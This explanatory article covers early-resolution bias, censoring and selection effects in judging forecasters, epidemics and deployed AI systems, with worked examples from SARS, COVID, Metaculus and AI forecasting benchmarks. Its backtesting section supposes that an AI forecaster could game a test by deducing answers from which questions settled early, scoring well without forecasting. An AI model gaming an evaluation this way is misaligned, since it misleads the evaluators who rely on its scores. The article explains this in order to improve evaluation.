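# Judging AI forecasts and safety records before all the results are in

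## Why the first results can mislead

The first outcomes to arrive are often a poor sample of the rest, which can mislead anyone who judges a forecaster, a medical treatment or a new AI system early. If a forecasting question asks whether a war will start by a certain date, it can resolve "yes" as soon as the war starts, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Some harms from a product appear in its first week and others only after years. Epidemiologists, insurers and clinical trial statisticians have long dealt with this problem, and most of the methods for judging AI forecasts and safety records early come from them.

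An epidemic gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose 100 people fall ill on the same day, and 20 of them will die on day 10 while the other 80 will recover on day 20. A doctor who counts on day 15 finds 20 dead and 80 still ill. Dividing deaths by settled cases (deaths plus recoveries) gives 20/20, a fatality rate of 100%. On day 20 the same calculation gives 20/100, the correct rate of 20%. If recoveries instead came on day 10 and deaths on day 20, the doctor would find 80 recovered and nobody dead on day 15, and would calculate a rate of 0%. Both errors occur even though the records are accurate, and they would be just as large in an epidemic ten times the size.

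When deaths come early, dividing by all 100 patients gives the correct 20% on day 15, but it gives zero on day 9. In a growing epidemic, a large share of patients at any time have not reached their day 10, so this method underestimates the death rate.

That second ratio produced the early death rates for SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003. Health officials first put the rate below 4% and later at 6% to 7%, according to CIDRAP News' *Estimates of SARS death rates revised upward* (2003). On 7 May the World Health Organization (WHO) raised its estimate to 14–15%, when the plain ratio was 7.2% (495 deaths among 6,903 cases). The plain ratio had risen slowly for weeks because people who were already ill were dying, but some observers wrongly concluded that the virus was becoming more lethal, as Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues report in *Methods for Estimating the Case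 Fatality Ratio* (2005).

WHO also warned that the settled-cases ratio comes out too high during an outbreak because SARS patients die sooner than they recover. The U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *U.N. Health Agency Puts Overall SARS Death Rate at 14-15 Percent* reprints the warning. But the ratio did reasonably well in Hong Kong. Ghani and colleagues found that patients there spent 23 days in hospital on average whether they died or went home, so deaths were not recorded sooner than recoveries. The eventual death rate among the 1,606 patients they analysed was 14.2%. The direction of the error depends on which outcome happens faster, and an evaluator has to find that out for each disease or kind of forecasting question.

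WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) lists 774 deaths among 8,096 cases, a final worldwide rate of 9.6%, which is lower than the May estimate. Mainland China accounts for the gap, because it had about two thirds of the cases and a recorded rate of 7%, compared with 15% in the rest of the world. So the better method got the timing right, and the remaining difference came from which patients were included in the average.

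The choice of denominator still mattered as much seventeen years later. In *Estimating Case Fatality and Case Recovery Rates of COVID-19*, Khafaie and Rahim (2021) applied different formulas to the April 2020 figures and got fatality rates of 6.2% and 21.2%.

### From patients to forecasts

A forecasting question such as "Will X happen by the end of 2030?" resembles the disease with early deaths. It can resolve "yes" on any day, but it usually can't resolve "no" until its scheduled date, the last date by which it must settle. The question's writer sets that date at the start, and it can be a long way off. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the user isinlor (2020) asked about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The question opened in August 2020 and has a scheduled date of 31 December 2034.

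An evaluator who does not want to wait for all the results picks a data cut-off, a date on which to stop collecting results and judge the record. Any question without a settled outcome by that date is called an open question.

The harm done by the cut-off depends on the kind of event. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, distinguishes scheduled from unscheduled events. The outcome of a scheduled event, such as an election, becomes known at a fixed time. Unscheduled events, such as natural disasters and technological milestones, can happen at any time before a deadline. An election's date doesn't depend on who will win, so a batch of settled election questions contains wins and losses in their ordinary proportions. A question about an unscheduled event settles as soon as the event happens, but otherwise stays open until the deadline.

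Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster answers 100 questions about whether various unscheduled events will happen by the end of 2030, and gives each event a probability of 20%. Suppose also that the forecaster is exactly right, and 20 of the events will happen, four in each year. At a data cut-off at the end of 2027, eight questions have settled, all as "yes". The rate of "yes" among settled questions is therefore 100%, although the forecaster was right to say 20%.

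The usual test that this forecaster appears to fail is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 20% many times sees the event about one time in five. The other common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For a forecast of 20% the two possible scores are:

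- event happens: (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64
- event does not happen: (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04

At the end of 2027 the forecaster's average is therefore 0.64, which is very poor. At the end of 2030, with 20 events and 80 non-events, it will be 0.16. A rival who said 90% to everything would score 0.01 at the end of 2027 and 0.65 at the end of 2030. The interim table ranks the two in the wrong order by a wide margin, and the rival needed no knowledge of the questions to come first.

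Questions about whether something will last mislead in the opposite direction. The question "Will this encryption standard remain unbroken through 2030?" can resolve early only as "no", so a forecaster who sensibly said 80% looks overconfident for years. Lehmann calls the general distortion "surprisingly-early bias"; a plainer term is early-resolution bias.

### A newly deployed AI system

Safety records can also mislead because the systems being tracked start on different days. Suppose 100 companies install an AI agent on 1 January and another 900 install it on 1 June. In any month, a company that has not yet had a serious incident has a 2% chance of having one. This 2% is the hazard, which is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. By 30 June, about 29 of the 1,000 companies will have had an incident, and the vendor can truthfully report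 that 97% of its customers have had none. But over a full year of use, a company's chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21%.

Most of those customers had used the agent for only a month. In this simple case, we can recover the 2% by dividing by exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, which is roughly 1,470 company-months. The same problem arises in fast-growing epidemics. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, calculate that if cases double every two weeks and reports of deaths trail reports of cases by three weeks, the plain ratio of deaths to cases understates the fatality rate by a factor of about 2.8. Some AI products grow at that rate for a long time, which few epidemics do.

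The assumption that the hazard stays constant over time is also generous. An agent may delete the wrong files in its first week, but an attacker may not exploit a flaw in code it wrote until a year later. Almost all the harm found in a review after one month would be the quick kind, so a hazard estimated from that month may not hold for month twelve.

### Using cases whose outcome is still unknown

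The companies that have had no incident by 30 June are censored, meaning that the evaluator has observed them only up to some time and does not know what happens afterwards. Patients still in hospital and questions still open are censored too. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is a standard way to use such cases without knowing how they end. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times to an event. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains how to calculate it. For each time when an event occurs, the evaluator finds the share of cases still under observation that did not have the event, then multiplies these shares together.

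Suppose ten companies install an agent and one has an incident in the first month, so the share without one is 9/10. Four others installed the agent only a month before the data cut-off, so they have no second month of data. Of the five companies still under observation in the second month, one has an incident, so the share without one is 4/5. The estimated chance of getting through two months without an incident is 9/10 × 4/5 = 0.72, and the chance of an incident is 28%. Dividing the two incidents by all ten companies would give 20%, but this assumes the four had a safe second month that nobody observed. Leaving the four out would give 2/6, or 33%, but this ignores their safe first month.

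The calculation is accurate only if the four companies that dropped out would have had incidents in the second month at the same rate as the five that remained. That is usually a fair assumption when a case drops out because the study ended, and *Harvesting information from Kaplan-Meier plots* treats it as acceptable when a patient simply has not been enrolled long enough. But suppose the four companies switched the agent off because it had begun to behave erratically. The censoring is then informative, meaning that the cases lost from view differ in risk from those still observed. If all four would have had an incident in the second month, the true two-month figure is 60%, but the calculation still gives 28% because its inputs are the same. The same problem arises in medicine when patients move to another hospital because their treatment is failing, an example given in *A survival guide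 for drug survival studies in dermatology*.

Informative censoring can also make things look worse than they are. In *Informative Censoring*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 441 COVID-19 patients who received convalescent plasma in New York. When they censored patients on the day they went home, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 30-day mortality was 43.1%. Death records later showed that it was 24.0%. Younger and healthier patients had left early, and censoring them in effect gave them the same death rate as the very sick patients who stayed. Counting the discharged patients as alive after they left brought the estimate to 24.6%. Lin and colleagues point out that a larger sample would not have reduced the bias.

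A second condition, which matters a good deal for AI, is that early and late recruits must face the same risk at the same point in their follow-up (*Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials*). A vendor that updates its model in May breaks this condition, because customers who joined in January spent their first month using a different product from customers who joined after the update.

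For SARS, Ghani and colleagues adapted the method to two outcomes. Counting days from admission, they estimated the probabilities that a patient had died (D) or gone home (R) by the longest stay observed so far. They assumed that deaths and discharges would continue in the same proportion among the remaining patients, which gives a fatality rate of D/(D + R). On day 15 of the imaginary epidemic with early deaths, D is 0.2 and R is 0, so the estimate is again 100%. The assumption fails there because deaths and recoveries take different amounts of time, a weakness they acknowledge. Their fallback for the early weeks is more useful. It gives a range from D, which assumes that every remaining patient will recover, to 1 − R, which assumes that every one will die. In the imaginary epidemic the range is 20% to 100%, which is wide but contains the true rate. They recommend the range when more than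 60% of outcomes are unknown, and in Hong Kong the share was 86% in the first week of April 2003.

Survival analysis suits forecasting questions less well than it suits patients. It usually describes a population, and Lehmann notes that a set of forecasts may concern completely different and independent events, with no population behind them. Knowing how quickly last year's questions about corporate bankruptcies were settled helps little with an open question about an earthquake. In a hospital study, researchers can use other patients' outcomes to estimate the ones they don't yet know, but for open forecasts some of that information has to come from the forecaster's own probabilities.

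### Telling three problems apart

People tend to say of any early record that "it is too soon to tell", which runs together three different problems.

One reason the first results can mislead is that there are too few of them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 20% to each of ten unrelated scheduled events has about an 11% chance of seeing none of them happen (0.8¹⁰). Luck can make a forecaster look better or worse than they are. The remedy is more results or, until they come, a suitably wide margin of error.

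More results of the same sort, however, do not correct for selection by speed. If the forecaster in the earlier example had 1,000 questions instead of 100, 80 would be settled at the end of 2027, all of them "yes", and the estimate would have a smaller margin of error but would still be wrong. The evaluator has to choose cases by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out, or include the open ones in the calculation.

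The remaining problem is that some events have happened but are not yet in the record. The count for a past month keeps rising after the month ends, so the number of reports still to come has to be estimated from earlier delays. Some cases are never reported. Lipsitch and colleagues note that surveillance tends to miss mild illness, which raises the estimated fatality rate, while deaths recorded late lower it, so the two errors can partly offset each other. An AI incident list that misses small failures and receives reports of serious ones late could have the same offsetting errors.

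Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems show how a result can be recorded years after it is announced. In 2025 a panel of experts estimated the probability that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2027, 2030 and 2040; the median for 2030 was 20.4%. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts it, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. Largely for that reason, he put the probability for 2027 at 2%. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but the prize was still unclaimed in early December, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium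 Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Even if the solution was published that September, the institute would not accept it before September 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly settle as "no". The 2030 question is still open.

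## Which resolved questions can be counted

If an evaluator scores whatever has settled by the data cut-off, the outcomes have helped to choose the sample. A short formula gives the size of the error. Take a group of questions that all have the same probability of ending as "yes". By the cut-off, a question can have settled because the event happened or because something ruled it out, so among the settled questions

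share of "yes" = P(happened by now) / [P(happened by now) + P(ruled out by now)]

where P stands for probability. For a question about whether an unscheduled event will happen by a deadline, the second probability is usually zero until that deadline, so the share is 100% whether the true probability was 2% or 90%. Once the scheduled date has passed, every event has either happened or failed to happen, so the bottom of the fraction equals one and the formula gives the true probability.

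Most records mix short and long deadlines, which makes the error harder to notice. Suppose a perfect forecaster answers 100 one-year questions and 100 five-year questions on the same day and gives each a probability of 40%. Suppose also that the hazard is constant, so each five-year event has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.6^(1/5)) of happening in the first year. After one year, 40 of the one-year events have happened and 60 have not. About 10 of the five-year events have happened, and the other 90 questions are still open. The evaluator finds 50 "yes" outcomes among 110 settled questions, or 45%, although the forecaster correctly said 40%.

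| Data cut-off | Settled as "yes" | Settled as "no" | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 50 | 60 | 45% |
| End of year 2 | 58 | 60 | 49% |
| End of year 3 | 66 | 60 | 53% |
| End of year 4 | 74 | 60 | 55% |
| End of year 5 | 80 | 120 | 40% |

The error grows for four years because the five-year questions add only "yes" outcomes during that time. An evaluator who waits from year one to year four therefore gets a worse estimate despite having more data. The error disappears when the last 60 questions settle.

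The early Brier score is also misleading. At the end of year one, the forecaster's average is 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question, even though the forecaster knew the exact probability of every event. Once every question has resolved, the average is 0.24.

### Questions that can end early as "no"

Questions about whether something will last distort the record in the opposite direction. Suppose the 100 five-year questions in the example instead ask whether various companies will stay independent, and the forecaster correctly gives each a 40% chance of lasting the full five years. With a constant hazard, about 17 of the companies lose their independence in the first year, and those questions settle as "no". The settled questions then contain 40 "yes" outcomes and 77 "no" outcomes, so 34% are "yes". Metaculus's general FAQ gives a real case, in which a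 question about whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021 settled early as "no" when the rate fell below 5%.

The wording of a question can determine the direction of the bias. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) describes a best-of-three series in which Alice leads Bob by one game to none. If each game is a coin toss, Alice has a 75% chance of winning the series. After the second game, half of such series are over, and Alice has won all of them. An evaluator who counted only the settled questions at that point would find that "Will Alice win?" resolved "yes" 100% of the time and "Will Bob win?" 0% of the time, although the correct forecasts were 75% and 25%.

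Some questions can end early either way. Hoga and Lehmann's example is whether a particular person will succeed a company's chief executive. The question ends as "yes" if that person is appointed and as "no" if the person dies or somebody else is appointed, and any of these can happen at any time. The errors cancel only if early "yes" and "no" outcomes arrive in the same proportion as the final ones. Suppose the true probability is 40%. If 10% of such questions have ended as "yes" and 15% as "no" by the cut-off, the share of "yes" among resolved questions is 10/25, which is correct. If 5% have ended as "yes" and 20% as "no", the share is 20%. The Hong Kong SARS figures came out about right because the early outcomes arrived in roughly their final proportion.

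### The size of the bias on a real platform

Lehmann first measured the bias in a simulation, where he could be sure the forecasts were right. He generated 100,000 independent events, each with its own bell-shaped distribution of possible dates, and gave each a random scheduled date. The simulated forecaster always stated the exact probability that the event would happen by that date. When Lehmann checked calibration at ten evenly spaced cut-offs, the forecasts looked too low at every one except the last, by which time every scheduled date had passed. In his simulation a "no" could come only on the scheduled date, so the error could go in only one direction.

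He then examined 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 settled Metaculus questions, with a data cut-off in August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had a scheduled date after the cut-off. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026, which they did in 2021. Another was whether the US would list the gray wolf as threatened or endangered again before 2030. For a given forecast, events happened 1.47 percentage points more often with these 35 questions in the sample than without them.

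That shift is close to the maximum possible, since adding 35 "yes" outcomes to the other 1,983 questions can raise the overall rate by at most 1.7 points if every question counts equally. The shift was small because Metaculus had been running for years and most of its questions had reached their deadlines. The error is also small if the perfect forecaster from the earlier example answers a new batch of 200 questions every year for ten years. The share of "yes" among all settled questions is then 43%, because only about one in twenty of them settled before its deadline. A new platform, or a set of questions about distant AI milestones, doesn't have many questions past their deadlines to dilute the error.

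Lehmann also writes that questions that resolve early must, by definition, be about events that occurred. The unemployment question shows that this is too strong. In a sample with many questions about whether something will last, the shift could be zero or negative.

Lehmann points out that the bias can also hide a real fault. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested five combinations of AI models on 1,499 questions and waited until every deadline had passed. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. If the researchers had counted only the questions that settled early, the higher share of "yes" outcomes could have made these forecasts look well calibrated.

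### AI forecasters tested on past questions

Early settlement can also make an AI forecaster look better than it is. Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often use backtesting, in which they give a model only information from before a past date and ask it about events whose outcomes they already know. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain the flaw with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can mark the answer only if it is "yes", because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2040. Anyone who knows the traveller comes from 2035 can therefore infer that the answer is "yes" without knowing anything about aliens.

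The deduction also works for "no". In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher who included that question in a 2025 test would have revealed that the answer was "no", because "yes" was not possible until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

Paleka and colleagues searched published datasets for questions that had settled early and needed no forecasting. These made up at least 3.8% of a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, which covered questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024 and included one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. They made up at least 10% of a dataset by Tao and colleagues, which covered questions settled by August 2024.

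These shares are large enough to matter. Suppose an honest forecaster would have given each of the early events a 20% chance. Its Brier score on each would be 0.64, while a model that deduces the answer would score close to zero. If 3.8% of the questions are of this kind, deducing the answers improves the model's average Brier score by about 0.024. With 10%, the improvement is 0.064. Both gains are larger than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in Bosse and colleagues' test, which was 0.015 (0.134 against 0.149).

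Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any model took this shortcut, and they note that rankings might still hold if all models took it equally. But an evaluator can't tell from the score whether a model took it. A model that uses the clue scores well without forecasting, while a sensible forecast that ignores the clue scores badly.

### Choosing questions by their scheduled date

Lehmann's solution is to count only questions whose scheduled date has passed, whatever their outcome and whenever they resolved. Paleka and colleagues propose nearly the same rule for backtests, requiring that the evaluator be able to verify every possible answer at the time of the test.

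At the end of year one in the earlier example, the evaluator counts the 100 one-year questions, 40 of which resolved "yes". The evaluator excludes the five-year questions, both the 90 still open and the ten already resolved, since those ten results are available early only because they were "yes". A one-year question that resolved in its second week still counts, because it would have been in the sample by the end of the year whatever its outcome. The rule works because the question's writer set the deadline before anyone knew the outcome.

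An excluded question can be counted once its deadline passes. An evaluator in December 2026 can count the Taliban question but has to wait until 2030 to count the gray wolf question.

It is safer to filter by the deadline in the question's own text, as it stood when forecasters answered, than by the platform's listed resolution date. Metaculus includes a scheduled resolution time in the data it offers to programmers, which is easy to filter by. But its general FAQ warns that the resolution date listed for a question is "often nothing more than an approximation" and that the platform uses it for purposes such as sorting. If someone moves the listed date earlier after an event happens, the filter will include questions it is meant to exclude.

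Filtering questions by the date they actually settled does not work, even when every outcome is available. Suppose the evaluator waits five years, until all 200 questions have settled, then compares those that took up to a year with those that took longer. The quick group contains all the one-year questions and the ten five-year questions that settled early, and 45% of its outcomes are "yes". The slow group has 30 "yes" and 60 "no" outcomes, so 33% are "yes". The forecasts seem too low for short questions and too high for long ones, although they were right for both. Sorting by scheduled length gives 40% "yes" in each group.

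Another common shortcut is to count every question that resolved in a given calendar year. Metaculus, for example, quotes a Brier score of 0.107 for one of its aggregate forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021. This method can work on a platform of steady size. If the platform launches 100 five-year questions each January, all at 40%, then after the first few years 40% of each year's resolutions will be "yes", because early "yes" outcomes from newer questions replace those that older questions produced in earlier years. But if the number of new questions doubles every year, the newer questions outnumber the older ones and 82% of the year's resolutions are "yes". An evaluator needs to know how fast the platform had grown before trusting the figure.

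### What the filter leaves out

The filter sometimes removes every forecast. Lehmann's example is the US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California, which give the chance of a large earthquake within 30 years. In 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes, with magnitudes of up to 7.1, struck an area where the forecast chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 was less than 10%. The forecasts cover many areas and their scheduled date is in 2038, so under the filter none of them counts until then, including this apparent miss.

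More often the filter leaves a sample of short-term questions. A platform that opened two years ago has no five-year questions that pass, and a model released last spring has only questions that run for a few months. Bosse and colleagues lost no questions to the filter because they designed their test around it. Their system wrote the questions in late September and early October 2025, all with deadlines by 31 December, and they settled them in the second half of January. As a result, no question ran for more than about three months. They noticed that questions about whether a large institution would act on an announced plan within three months almost always resolved as "no". A forecaster can do well on such questions by knowing that bureaucracies are slow, but that knowledge may not help much with forecasting the same plans over five years.

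The remaining sample can therefore be used to judge short forecasts but not long ones. Suppose the forecaster who said 40% to everything was right about the one-year questions, but the true figure for the five-year questions was 80%. At the end of year one, the filtered record shows 40 "yes" outcomes in 100, which matches the forecast. Yet about 28 of the five-year events have already happened, and the forecaster would have expected about 10. The filter discards this useful evidence, and recovering it requires a method that also uses open questions.

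The filter also can't fix a set of questions written after the events. Some researchers generate backtests from news articles, and Paleka and colleagues point out that news reports mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The question survives the filter because its deadline has passed, but nobody would have thought to ask it beforehand, so its wording suggests the answer. On one dataset of this kind, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

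A system that generates questions from the news can also miss reasonable ones. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists write less about it, so the system is unlikely to generate a question about its revenue later that year, even though a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question.

### Overdue questions

Some questions pass their scheduled date and still have no recorded outcome. If the evaluator leaves them out, the bias can return, because a "no" is often harder to establish than a "yes". Bosse and colleagues found that a lack of news is good evidence that a famous event, such as a US attack on Greenland, did not happen, but poor evidence for obscure events. One of their questions was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under certain orders. Their Gemini 3 Pro agents got it wrong because they took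 a lack of search results to mean that the office had added nobody.

Suppose 100 questions are due, and the correct answer is "yes" for 40 and "no" for 60. All 40 "yes" outcomes are on record, but nobody has settled 15 of the "no" questions. The share of "yes" among settled questions is then 40/85, or 47%, instead of 40%. This 7-point error is as large as the one the filter was meant to remove.

The best solution is to settle the missing questions. With AI help, Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question carefully, so 15 overdue questions would take a little over three hours. Fully automatic settlement is faster but less reliable. Their system made four errors in a sample of 100 questions that the expert checked by hand. Where an outcome remains unclear, the evaluator can give a range, as Ghani and colleagues did for SARS patients still in hospital.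 Counting all 15 overdue questions first as "no" and then as "yes" gives a range of 40% to 55%.

A delay between the last scheduled date and the evaluation also helps, because official figures often come out weeks after the period they describe. Bosse and colleagues allowed about two weeks. The delay has to apply to every question, because if the evaluator accepts early answers from January's questions while still waiting for the rest, the quick answers are over-represented again.

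### Annulled questions

A platform may also decide that a question has no valid answer. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when it is unclear what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question was badly specified or one of its assumptions failed. It scores neither kind. Before April 2023 it used "ambiguous" for both, so readers can't tell from the label alone why an older question was not scored.

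Annulments are common enough to change a result. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical rate at about 8%, and estimate that about 4% of their own system's questions need annulment. Suppose 100 questions are due, 40 of them would resolve "yes", and 8 are annulled. If the annulments are unrelated to the outcome, the expected share of "yes" stays at 40%. The share rises to 43% (40/92) if all eight would have resolved "no", and falls to 35% (32/92) if all eight would have resolved "yes".

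Annulment can depend on the outcome. Metaculus describes questions that have a clear route to "yes" but no clear way to establish "no", so they can realistically end only in "yes" or annulment. Scoring only the "yes" cases would recreate early-resolution bias, even after the deadline. Metaculus considers these questions biased and says they create bad incentives unless it annuls them. An evaluator who finds such a question in an older record should drop it even if it resolved "yes".

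Other annulments are probably harmless. In Bosse and colleagues' hand-checked sample, the expert found three questions that needed annulment, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped collection of the necessary data. The shutdown had no obvious connection with what the data would have shown. The study's automatic system recognised only one of the three and answered the other two "yes" or "no", so a low annulment count can also result from poor checking. An evaluator should publish the number of annulled questions, the reason for each, and how the result would change if they had all resolved the same way.

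### How Metaculus treats early settlement

Lehmann reports in a footnote that Metaculus adjusts for early-resolution bias in its public track record, but he does not describe the adjustment. The displayed figures have changed before. A reader commented under *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* that the track-record page showed a Brier score of 0.092, while the post had quoted 0.126 for what the reader took to be roughly the same questions. The reader did not know why the scores differed. Anyone who quotes a score from such a page should record the date and the selection settings.

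An older analysis of Metaculus's AI forecasts shows how much the selection rule could matter in a small sample. In May 2023, Metaculus staff responded to a claim that the platform's AI forecasts were "near chance". They selected questions by topic and by whether they had resolved, and did not mention scheduled dates. The 64 yes-or-no questions had a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that six of the 64 were unlikely events that happened early, and that the forecast for each had been 20%. Without those six, the score would be 0.162, so filtering by scheduled date might have helped the staff defend the forecasts.

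Metaculus has a separate rule about early settlement for individual forecasters. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecaster's score on a question is averaged over the whole period from the question's opening to its scheduled closing date. If the question settles early, the remaining time counts as zero. The rule is meant to stop people from gaming questions such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Such a question can settle early only as "yes", so without the rule a forecaster could say nearly 100% at first and lower the figure as the deadline approaches. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) had described a similar incentive on other platforms.

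The rule makes early settlements count for less, but the filter is still needed. On Metaculus's main scale, where a constant forecast of 50% earns zero, a forecast of 40% earns −32 if the event happens and about +26 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster holds at 40% on a five-year question and the event happens after six months. The −32 applies to only a tenth of the period, so the final score is about −3. If the event does not happen, the forecaster receives the +26 only after five years. At the end of year one, the forecaster's record on five-year questions therefore has about ten small losses and no gains.

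## Comparing what has happened with what was expected by now

The scheduled-date filter leaves out long-range questions until their deadlines pass, but a simple comparison lets evaluators use them sooner. For each forecast, the evaluator finds the probability that the event would have happened by the data cut-off. The sum of these probabilities is the number of events the forecaster expected by then, which the evaluator compares with the number that happened.

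In the earlier example of 100 five-year events, each given a 40% chance, the forecaster expected about 10 to happen in the first year. If 28 have happened by then, the evaluator can conclude four years before the deadline that the forecasts are probably much too low. The comparison includes questions that are still open, because each adds 0.1 to the expected total and nothing to the observed one.

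Epidemiologists test disease models in the same way. In *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation*, Brentnall and Cuzick (2020) compared how many of 132,139 women who attended breast screening in Washington State developed cancer with how many their model predicted. They warn that some studies add up each person's risk only to the day the event happened. Their example is a group of babies, all of whom will die within 200 years. A researcher who counts each baby's risk only up to its age at death will expect fewer deaths than there are babies.

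The same mistake can badly distort a forecasting record. Suppose 100 events each had an 80% chance of happening by the cut-off, and 80 of them happened. Suppose also that, on average, half of that probability, or 40%, had built up by the time each of the 80 occurred. Counting the probability for those 80 only up to the dates they happened gives 80 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.8 = 48 expected events, so a perfect forecaster appears to have expected 32 too few. The mistake hardly matters when each event has a 10% chance, because it gives 9.5 expected events instead of 10.

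For cases that drop out before the cut-off for unrelated reasons, Brentnall and Cuzick recommend adding up the hazard over the time each case was under observation. If F is the probability that the event has happened by some date, the accumulated hazard is −ln(1 − F), which is 1.61 when F is 80%. Adding up the hazard only until the date of each event does not introduce bias, and in the example above the total averages 80.

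### Dillon's date questions

In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, examined whether forecasters on Metaculus had expected too much or too little AI progress. He collected all 259 of the platform's AI questions and used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the outcome was likely to be obvious.

Forty-one of the questions asked when something would happen. Forecasters answer such questions with a forecast curve, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date. Seven of the 41 had settled, six of them early. Five of those six had settled before the community's curve reached even 25%, so AI seemed to be moving faster than expected.

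Dillon suspected a selection effect, so he went back to all 41 questions and sorted them by the probability that the event would have happened by the time of his study. He had only the quartiles of each forecast, not the full curve, so the expected counts are ranges:

| Forecast chance by the cut-off | Questions | Expected events | Observed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
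| 25–50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

Seven events is near the bottom of the range, so progress no longer looks unexpectedly fast. It had looked fast because the community's median date had passed for only seven of the 41 questions, and the other 34 could only settle early or stay open.

The table is weak evidence that progress has been slower than expected. Among the 11 questions with a chance of at least 25%, the community expected between 5.75 and 8.5 events, and four happened. One question in the top group perhaps should have settled as "yes", according to comments on it, which would make five. The 30 questions in the bottom group add little, because their forecasts could have averaged 2% or 20%. The three events that happened would be far more than expected at 2%, but only half the expected number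 at 20%.

### The chance of a count this low

Dillon also examined 41 settled questions about whether some development would occur by a given date. The community's median forecasts added up to 17.5 expected events, but only 11 happened. To find out how easily luck could produce such a gap, he used the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when the events are independent but have different chances.

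The calculation adds one question at a time. Suppose three events have chances of 20%, 50% and 70%. After the first, the probability of no events is 0.8 and of one event is 0.2. Adding the second gives 0.4 for none, 0.5 for one and 0.1 for two. For example, exactly one event can come about in two ways, with a total probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Adding the third gives:

- no events: 0.12
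- one event: 0.43
- two events: 0.38
- three events: 0.07

Dillon found that if the median forecasts for his 41 questions were right, there was a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer events. Using the community's more cautious 25th-percentile forecasts, which added up to 13.7 expected events, the chance was 25%.

The Brier score did not reveal the problem. The community scored 0.2027, and Dillon calculated an expected score of 0.2032 for perfectly calibrated forecasts. The Brier score squares each error, so it does not show whether the forecasts were mostly too high or too low, but a comparison of counts does.

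### Selection among the yes-or-no questions

Dillon used only the settled yes-or-no questions because he did not think the selection problem applied to them. But these questions can settle early if the event happens, and any that did so added to the 11 observed events. Three of his questions asked whether something would *not* happen, but he reversed them, so an early settlement still meant that the event had occurred. The bias therefore made the observed count too high relative to the expected count, and correcting it would widen the shortfall. Suppose three of the 11 events came from questions whose deadlines were still ahead, each with a forecast of 30%. Without them, there would be eight events against 16.6 expected.

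The correction would probably be small, because all these questions had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days. Overdue questions could matter more. The person who wrote many of the unsettled AI questions told Dillon that he intended to settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he had not done so. The true shortfall was larger than the one Dillon found if most of these developments had failed to occur, and smaller if many had occurred. If all 40 were yes-or-no questions with the same average forecast as the 41 Dillon used, about 43%, then about 24 would have to settle as "yes" for the combined count to match the forecasts.

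### Why AI questions move together

The 2.5% figure also assumes that the questions were independent, which Dillon thought unlikely. A better training method or a fall in chip prices can help AI systems pass several thresholds in the same year, and a chip shortage can delay progress towards all of them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared models' scores on twelve AI benchmarks and found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. The main factor behind the scores also tracked the models' release dates.

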